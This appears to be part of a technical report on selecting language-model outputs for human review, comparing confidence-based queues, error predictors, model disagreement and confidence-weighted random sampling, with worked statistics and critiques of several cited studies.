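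Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would fix every faulty cell in the queue and spoil none, but nobody corrected the queue to test this. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who fixes 80% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers, would raise accuracy only to about 93.4%. If the same person reviewed randomly chosen cells, accuracy would fall to about 91.3%, so the choice of cells matters even more when reviewers make mistakes.

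The review screen highlights the value on the source page, which should help reviewers avoid changing correct answers to wrong ones. It also shows the third agent's verdict on each candidate value, but in the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict corrected fewer of its errors.

### Five errors among 40 items, none among 24

A smaller study seems to show a much larger benefit from reviewing low-confidence items. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used GPT-5 to help produce reference answers for 23 trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, GPT-5 compared three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, then chose or wrote a final answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts reviewed the 40 items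 with the lowest confidence and 24 random items from the rest. They overruled GPT-5 on 5 of the 40 and none of the 24.

Taken literally, error rates of 12.5% and zero imply an infinite lift. But suppose that confidence is unrelated to correctness, so that the five errors could be anywhere among the 64 items. The probability that all five would fall in the group of 40 is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60) = 0.086.

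A one-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A single error in the random group would have raised it to 0.26. With no errors in 24 items, that group's true error rate could still be as high as 11.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), nearly the rate in the low-confidence group. If the true rates were 12.5% and 4%, a study would need about 160 items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

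The experts also reviewed the two groups differently. Only one checked each low-confidence item, while both checked each random item, so they were more likely to catch errors in the random group. The items were GPT-5's decisions about reference answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how well confidence would rank the outputs of the extraction system that the study later tested.

### Asking a model to choose its own check set

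During a disaster, managers can use a language model to sort tweets, but they have time to check only some of the labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) sets the review budget at 20%. In one task, four models labelled 500 tweets from each of six disasters as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid. In the other, they labelled 300 tweets from each of ten disasters according to which of five kinds of information they contained.

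The researchers compared two ways to choose the check set. In the first, the model saw one labelled tweet at a time and gave a probability that the label was right, and the 20% of tweets with the lowest probabilities went to review. In the second, it saw 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets at once and picked the 20% whose labels were most likely to be wrong. The table converts the published accuracies, averaged over disasters, into approximate capture rates. Random review would catch 20% of the wrong labels.

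| Task and model | One at a time | Lists of 25 | Lists of 50 | Lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for aid, GPT-4o | 50% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Useful for aid, GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Useful for aid, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Useful for aid, Mistral 7B | 26% | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Kind of information, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 56% | 47% |
| Kind of information, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
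| Kind of information, Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Kind of information, Mistral 7B | 35–39% | 19% | 21% | 18% |

(Two of Mistral's accuracies differ between tables in the paper, hence the range.)

Asking about one tweet at a time was the safer method, matching or beating random selection in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster. Lists worked better for GPT-4o on the first task, but on the second they did worse for every model, and the two small models' picks were about as good as random ones. For these figures, dela Cruz and colleagues assumed that the disaster manager fixes every wrong label in the check set, which they acknowledge is too optimistic.

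Longer lists had no consistent effect on how many errors the models found, but usually led to fewer usable replies. Models returned too many or too few tweets, repeated some, or altered the codes that identified them. When they had to copy the full text, they sometimes corrected its grammar. Short codes or numbers worked much better as identifiers than full text or keywords.

The order of the list also changed the picks. The researchers shuffled each list ten times and took a majority vote. For GPT-4o on the second task with lists of 100, agreement between the shuffled runs averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical picks and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

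Another disadvantage of small lists is that the model must pick five tweets from every list of 25, even if one list contains ten errors and the next has none. Ranking all the tweets together avoids this, but it requires a separate score for each tweet.

Speed is the main argument for lists. Llama took 18.4 seconds to rate 100 tweets one at a time and about 3 seconds to pick from one list of 100. But if the 3 seconds covers only a single pass, ten shuffled passes would take about 30 seconds, which is longer than rating the tweets separately.

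Some of the list results are also unreliable. For Llama on the California earthquake, reported accuracy falls from 73% before review to 71% after it, which is impossible on the same tweets if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

For that earthquake, even a good choice of tweets to check left GPT-4o less accurate than giving every tweet the more common label, which would have been right 84% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right on 67%, and checking the fifth of tweets with its lowest confidence raised that only to 77%. A better prompt or classifier would have helped more than any method of choosing what to review.

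### A second model that predicts errors

Confidence scores can be inputs to another model instead of being used directly. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, do this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. Their predictor is a ridge regression, a linear formula that limits the size of its weights so that it does not fit the training examples too closely. It estimates the probability that the language model's decision is right, from three kinds of input:

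- the probabilities of the possible answer tokens, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two and how widely the probability is spread
- the confidence that the model states, both as a number and as a band from very low to very high
- whether the model first answered that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy did not clearly cover the case

When the model gives an inconclusive answer, the program asks again and allows only yes or no. The predictor still uses the first reply as a signal.

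To train it, the team needs examples that people have already judged correctly. Bachar and colleagues used about 3,500 training examples for a set of English texts and about 800 for a set of short videos in 12 languages. They also tried measures taken from the model's step-by-step reasoning, but left them out because reasoning inflated the model's confidence and made calibration worse.

The predictor improved on raw confidence more for the texts than for the videos. On the texts, its AUC was higher than that of the best raw token score by an average of 0.037 across seven language models. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, from 0.836 to 0.935, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing (0.905 to 0.906). On the videos, the average gain across nine models was only 0.002, and the predictor did worse than raw confidence for six of them.

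The video test included only 45 errors for each model, so an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.92, and most of the differences in that test could be due to chance. The text result may be too favourable. Each text appears several times, once for each category, and if copies of the same text were in both the training and test sets, prediction was easier than it would be for new texts.

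### Why the reported savings disappear

Bachar and colleagues report large savings when the trained predictor chose what to review. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, trusting every decision would cost the team $127 in undetected errors. The reported cost was $38 with the predictor and $132 with the best raw score.

The $38 can't be right as a total, because the predictor sent 148 decisions to review, and those reviews alone cost about $89. The test set had 135 errors, so each undetected error costs about $0.94. A review costs about 64% as much, or $0.60.

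The problem is that the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Catching an error already removes it from the list of undetected errors, but the formula also subtracts its cost from the cost of the review. The next table includes the saving only once.

| Model, text test | Trust everything | Raw score, reported | Raw score, recalculated | Predictor, reported | Predictor, recalculated |
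|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $127 | $132 | $229 | $38 | $127 |
| GPT-4o | $127 | $74 | $183 | $51 | $134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $127 | $74 | $175 | $41 | $133 |
| Qwen3-14B | $127 | $98 | $138 | $56 | $153 |

The predictor still cost less than raw confidence for six of the seven models on the texts. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught about 95 errors in 148 reviews, while raw confidence caught about 103 in 331. But it did not clearly cost less than trusting every decision, for any model on either dataset.

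At these prices, a decision is worth reviewing only if it has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Bachar and colleagues chose their threshold with the faulty formula, and that threshold usually sent a decision to review when its estimated chance of error was above about 50%. A stricter threshold might have saved money. If a review had cost 40% as much as an error, the same 148 reviews would have saved about $33 of the $127. A predictor can therefore be much better than raw confidence and still not justify any review if reviews cost nearly as much as the errors they prevent.

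### What each signal costs and which errors it misses

| Signal | Cost beyond one run of the model | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between systems | At least one more run per item | Errors that the systems share |
| Repeated sampling of one model | Several more runs per item (the fact-checking study used 50) | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Trained error predictor | Hundreds or thousands of labelled outputs | Errors whose scores look like those of right answers, and errors of a kind absent from the labelled set |

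A second model can be cheap compared with a reviewer's time. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight orthopaedic studies for a total of $3.22. However, the two models often failed together. GPT-5.2 was not fully right on 56 of 384 items, and Gemini was fully right on only 11 of those. On another 43, an expert put both models' answers in the same category, partly correct or incorrect. Comparing the models would reveal those errors only if their faulty answers differed. (The abstract says that at least one model was fully right on 95% of items, but the paper's own table adds up to 88%.)

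Using more models catches more errors but produces a longer queue. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models extract 22 kinds of information from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer on 910 of 1,994 items, and 43 of those answers (4.7%) differed in meaning from the experts' reference. Each model was wrong on about 17% to 20% of all items. Reviewing every item without a unanimous answer would catch about 88% of any one model's errors, but it would mean reviewing 54% of the items, for a lift of only 1.6. In EviSearch, two agents produced a much shorter queue with a higher lift, but the queue left out 60% of the errors.

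A team that accepted every unanimous answer would miss some errors, mostly on items of medium difficulty. Under stricter scoring, which required the exact reference wording, 129 unanimous answers failed to match. Of these, 98 were on medium items and only 13 on the hardest, because the models rarely all agreed on the hardest ones. When they did agree on those, only 8 of 21 answers matched the experts'. A team could therefore accept unanimous answers for simple facts, such as the journal name, and still review every answer on topics such as how a study validated its results.

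Repeated sampling needs only one model, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the unsafe household tasks. Bachar and colleagues avoided repeated sampling because of the computing it requires in large moderation systems. Two agents with different access to a document can expose an error that comes from a missing page or an unread figure, but not a misunderstanding they share, such as a wrong reading of what belongs in a column.

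Of the three signals, only a trained predictor could learn to flag errors the model makes consistently and confidently. For example, if the model is often wrong on one category of post in the labelled data, a predictor that receives the category as an input can learn to flag those decisions. Bachar and colleagues' predictor uses only the model's probabilities, stated confidence and inconclusive replies, so it can't learn this from the category itself. Like a confidence threshold, a predictor needs new labels whenever the model, prompt or moderation policy changes.

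Disagreement also flags many items that are ambiguous rather than wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided human coders. In the disaster study, the tweets that models picked for checking often contained several kinds of information, so more than one label was defensible. In one queued EviSearch cell, one agent had entered "ADT" and the other "ADT alone" for the same hormone treatment. A reviewer can settle such a case by choosing a convention, and EviSearch stores these decisions as notes that its agents read on later runs. Without a convention, two reviewers may give different answers, and the measured correction rate will partly depend on which of them wrote the reference.

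## Text annotation for research: random sampling weighted by confidence

Researchers who use a language model to label thousands of texts often want to estimate an overall figure, such as the share of news articles that lean right. Checking the least confident labels first corrects some errors, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of that share or of the model's error rate.

### What a low-confidence queue leaves out

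Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the running example label online requests as polite or impolite. The model labels 300 of them polite. As before, 100 labels are wrong. To keep the arithmetic short, confidence has only two levels, and its AUC is 0.59.

| Confidence | Requests | Polite, labelled impolite | Impolite, labelled polite | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 28 | 8 | 18% |
| High | 800 | 48 | 16 | 8% |

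The model labels 300 requests as polite, but it misses 76 polite requests and wrongly includes 24 others, so the true number is 300 + 76 − 24 = 352. Staff who check 100 of the low-confidence labels find 18 errors on average, of which 14 are missed polite requests and 4 are requests wrongly labeled polite. Correcting these errors raises the count from 300 to only 310.

Staff can't estimate the overall error rate from the queue either. The error rate in the queue is 18%, nearly twice the true rate, while dividing the queue's 18 errors by all 1,000 labels gives 1.8%, which is far too low. A better confidence score makes the queue's rate more misleading because it puts more errors in the queue. Staff would see the same queue whether the high-confidence labels were all right or half of them were wrong.

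### Giving every label a known chance of review

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose texts for human labelling at random, but give the ones the model is unsure about a higher chance. Every text has some chance of selection, and the researcher records it. The estimate of the average label is then

average of the model's labels + (1/n) × sum over reviewed texts of [(human label − model label) ÷ chance of review],

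where n is the number of texts. A text with a 1 in 16 chance of review turns up in one sample out of 16 on average, so any correction to it counts 16 times. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the model's labels are. With enough texts, the method also gives a valid confidence interval.

In the example, let low-confidence labels have a 1 in 4 chance of review and high-confidence ones a 1 in 16 chance, which makes about 50 reviews of each. A typical sample contains 7 missed polite requests and 2 false ones at low confidence, and 3 and 1 at high confidence. With polite as 1 and impolite as 0, the estimated number of polite requests is

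300 + 4 × (7 − 2) + 16 × (3 − 1) = 352.

The same weights give the number of errors, 4 × 9 + 16 × 4 = 100. Estimates from individual samples will differ from these figures by an amount that depends on the outputs' chances of being selected.

### Finding errors and estimating totals need different weights

For labels with two values, the variance of the estimated count is the sum, over all wrong labels, of 1/(chance of review) − 1. This treats the 1,000 requests as the whole population of interest. The table applies this formula to several ways of allocating 100 reviews. Its last column gives the number of uniformly random reviews that would produce an equally accurate estimate using the same model labels.

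| Chance at low confidence | Chance at high confidence | Errors found on average | Standard error of the count | Equivalent random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 13.6% | 9.1% | 11 | 29 | 103 |
| 18% | 8% | 12 | 30 | 100 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 13 | 33 | 86 |
| 46% | 1% | 17 | 80 | 15 |
| 50% | 0% | 18 | no unbiased estimate | none |

The second row uses the best possible weighting. Zrnic and Candès show that a text's chance of review should ideally be proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. For two-valued labels, this is the square root of the probability that the label is wrong, so a label that is 2.25 times as likely to be wrong should be only 1.5 times as likely to be reviewed. Making the chance proportional to the probability itself, as in the third row, does exactly as well as uniform sampling. Stronger weighting finds more errors but makes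 the estimate worse, because the few high-confidence errors in the sample each have a large weight in the estimate.

Even with ideal sampling probabilities, a weak confidence score saves few human labels. Under the normal curves with an error rate of 10%, the saving is about 3% at an AUC of 0.6, 10% at 0.7 and 24% at 0.8. A score with an AUC of 0.6 barely improves an estimate, although a low-confidence queue based on it can find two-thirds more errors than random review.

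Zrnic and Candès measured larger savings on some data, using conventional prediction models instead of language models. Weighted sampling needed about 25% fewer responses than uniform sampling with the same predictions to estimate approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging from a Pew survey. It needed 20% to 25% fewer measurements in a study of protein structure, and over 60% fewer responses to estimate how income changes with age in US census data. The census saving is probably larger because errors in predicted income vary much more in size than errors in a yes-or-no answer.

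### Politeness, global warming and political bias

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4o's labels for 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles, all of which people had already labelled. After each label, GPT-4o gave an estimate of how likely the label was to be right. A small model, trained on the human labels collected so far, predicted labelling errors from these estimates, and each text's chance of review was based on the square root of the predicted squared error.

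They measured accuracy by effective sample size, the number of human labels on random texts that would give an equally accurate estimate without GPT-4o. The table converts their published gains for 500 human labels.

| Quantity estimated | Uniform sampling with GPT-4o's labels | Confidence-weighted sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 416 | 650 | +56% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 460 | 2,097 | +356% |
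| Link between words such as "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | 569 | 1,013 | +78% |
| Share of articles leaning left | 603 | 650 | +8% |
| Share of articles leaning right | 806 | 819 | +2% |

Only part of the difference comes from confidence. The weighted method also adjusted how much the estimate relied on GPT-4o's labels, and could ignore them if they didn't help. The uniform version always relied on them fully, so it could do worse than 500 human labels alone. For the two politeness effects, the chance of review also depended on how much a text could influence the estimate. This probably explains much of the 356% gain, since few requests may contain the words in question. The two simple shares gained only 8% and 2%, about what a modest AUC should give.

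Gligorić and colleagues also added noise to the confidence scores for the global warming headlines until average confidence no longer differed significantly between labels that matched the human ones and labels that did not. With 500 human labels, the gain over human labels alone fell only from 43% to 41%, while the uniform version lost 3%. Confidence therefore contributed little to the advantage on that task. The test also shows a safeguard against uninformative confidence, because the error predictor then learns to give every text a similar chance of being sampled.

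The random human labels mattered far more. GPT-4o agreed with people more on the headlines than on any of the other datasets, yet confidence intervals based on its labels alone never contained the value from the full human data, and the estimated relationship had the wrong sign.

### Mixing in uniform sampling

The fifth row of the earlier table shows how overconfidence can make an estimate much less precise. High-confidence labels have only a 1% chance of review, so each error found among them counts as 100 errors, and 100 reviews give an estimate only as precise as 15 random ones would. Averaging each label's chance of review with the uniform 10% gives 5.5% for high-confidence labels and 28% for the others, which makes the same 100 reviews as precise as 77 random ones.

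If a share τ of the sampling probability is spread uniformly, n reviews are worth at least τn randomly chosen ones, however misleading the confidence is. Zrnic and Candès recommend such a mixture and set τ to 0.5 by default when they have no earlier data to guide the choice. But the mixture may not be enough, because weighted sampling could do worse than uniform sampling when they trained the Pew survey model on only 10 responses. Updating the model after every 100 new responses fixed this and required about 30% to 35% fewer responses than uniform sampling.

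Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) later used GPT-4o's stated confidence directly in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They reused the politeness and political bias data and added news headlines labelled for misinformation. They first made each label's chance of review proportional to 1 minus its confidence. The resulting intervals were often wide, because overconfident labels had very small chances of review.

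Their remedy raises each sampling probability to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to fit the budget. A power of 1 keeps the original weighting, and a power of 0 makes sampling uniform. They choose the power that minimises the estimated variance, while allowing for mistakes in their estimates of the model's errors. Across the three text tasks, this method was essentially never worse than either uniform or fully weighted sampling, and it sometimes beat both. An intermediate power can beat both because, by the square-root rule, a power of ½ gives the ideal probabilities when confidence is calibrated and labels have two values. The method is guaranteed to do no worse than uniform sampling only when the sample is large and the best power is estimated well.

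### A random share of reviews after deployment

A team that mainly wants to fix errors can keep its low-confidence queue and use some of its checks on a random sample of all outputs. In the example, 80 checks of low-confidence labels and 20 random checks find about 16 errors, compared with 18 if all 100 checks go to the queue. The team finds about two fewer errors but gets an unbiased estimate of the error rate and some examples of errors the model made with high confidence.

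The team can also use the audit to check whether confidence still separates correct labels from incorrect ones. In the example, reviews of low-confidence labels alone would give an AUC of 0.5, because every checked label has the same confidence. Even with finer scores, the review queue covers only the bottom of the range. Random audits cover the whole range, so the team can pool recent audits and calculate the AUC as it did before deployment.

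At an error rate of 10%, twenty random checks a week find about two errors, so collecting the 77 needed to reliably distinguish an AUC of 0.6 from chance would take about nine months. If the team instead selects all its reviews at random with known probabilities, it can use every review to estimate the AUC, weighting each pair of one right and one wrong output by 1 divided by the product of their selection probabilities. With probabilities of 1 in 4 and 1 in 16, 100 reviews a week would find about 13 errors, although the unequal weights make each error somewhat less informative.

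### When the mix of material changes

The AUC can change with the mix of texts, even if the model performs as well as before on each kind. Suppose that half of a team's texts are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 40% wrong. The model gives every easy text a confidence of 0.9 and every hard one 0.7. Within each kind the AUC is 0.5, but over all texts it is 0.75, because most errors are on hard texts and most correct labels are on easy ones. If hard texts grow to 95% of the texts, the overall AUC falls to 0.54.

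Changing the mix can also reverse which of two scores is better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks errors perfectly within each of three groups but ranks outputs from different groups almost entirely by group. If the groups are equally large and half the outputs in each are wrong, its overall AUC is only 0.67. A second score has an AUC of 0.71 in every group and every mix, so it does better in this mix.

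To see how often this happens in real data, they analysed 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an open model, to questions from four tasks. Each answer had 35 uncertainty scores, which make 595 pairs. In the second half of the data, held back for confirmation, one score beat the other within all four tasks in 239 pairs. For 66 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks reversed the order. Converting each score to a rank within its task, using the first half of the data, removed all 66 reversals. Many reversals also depended on the definition of a correct answer. Of 62 found in the first half, only 13 persisted in the second half under all three definitions tried.

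Reversals were rarer for an image classifier tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures. When Movahhedrad and colleagues grouped the kinds of damage into four families, one score performed best in every family in 15 of 18 comparisons, and in all 15 it stayed ahead in every mix of the held-back images. When they treated 15 kinds of damage separately, one score performed best on every kind in 14 comparisons. Its lead held in ten of these, reversed in one and remained unresolved in three.

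These results measure AUC, not the number of errors found. The paper specifies a test of whether the choice of score changes the outcome of error review at a fixed budget, using another language model, Qwen3-8B, and answers checked by people. That test has not been run, so the reversals do not yet show that reviewers would find fewer errors.

A team should be able to tell which types of output it has audited, so it helps to record the type of each one. If only the proportions of the types change later, the team can reweight its old labelled outputs to the new mix and recalculate the AUC without new labels. It still needs new random audits to find out whether the model's errors or confidence have changed within a type.

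### How many clean audits justify skipping review

Random audits can also show that an error rate is low enough to stop reviewing. If the true rate is q, the probability that k random checks find no errors is (1 − q)ᵏ. This falls below 5% once k exceeds about 3/q, so that many checks without an error show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free checks, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. In Lijo's example, where checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, showing that the rate is below that threshold takes 352.

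If the checks find a single error, the number required for 1% rises from 299 to about 470. A model's true error rate usually has to be well below q for the model to pass with no errors. At a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 checks is only 22%, and even at 0.1% it is 74%.

The rule assumes that the checks are independent random draws from the outputs that will go unreviewed. Errors that occur together break this assumption. If 300 audited values come from 30 documents, and the ten values from each document are always all correct or all wrong, the audit gives only as much information as 30 independent checks and can rule out only error rates above about 10%. Drawing one value from each of 300 random documents would avoid this problem.

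The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor misses a fifth of them, 299 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. The result also covers only the kind of material audited. If a team certifies a model on a mix of half easy and half hard texts, and later texts are mostly hard, the old audits no longer support skipping review.
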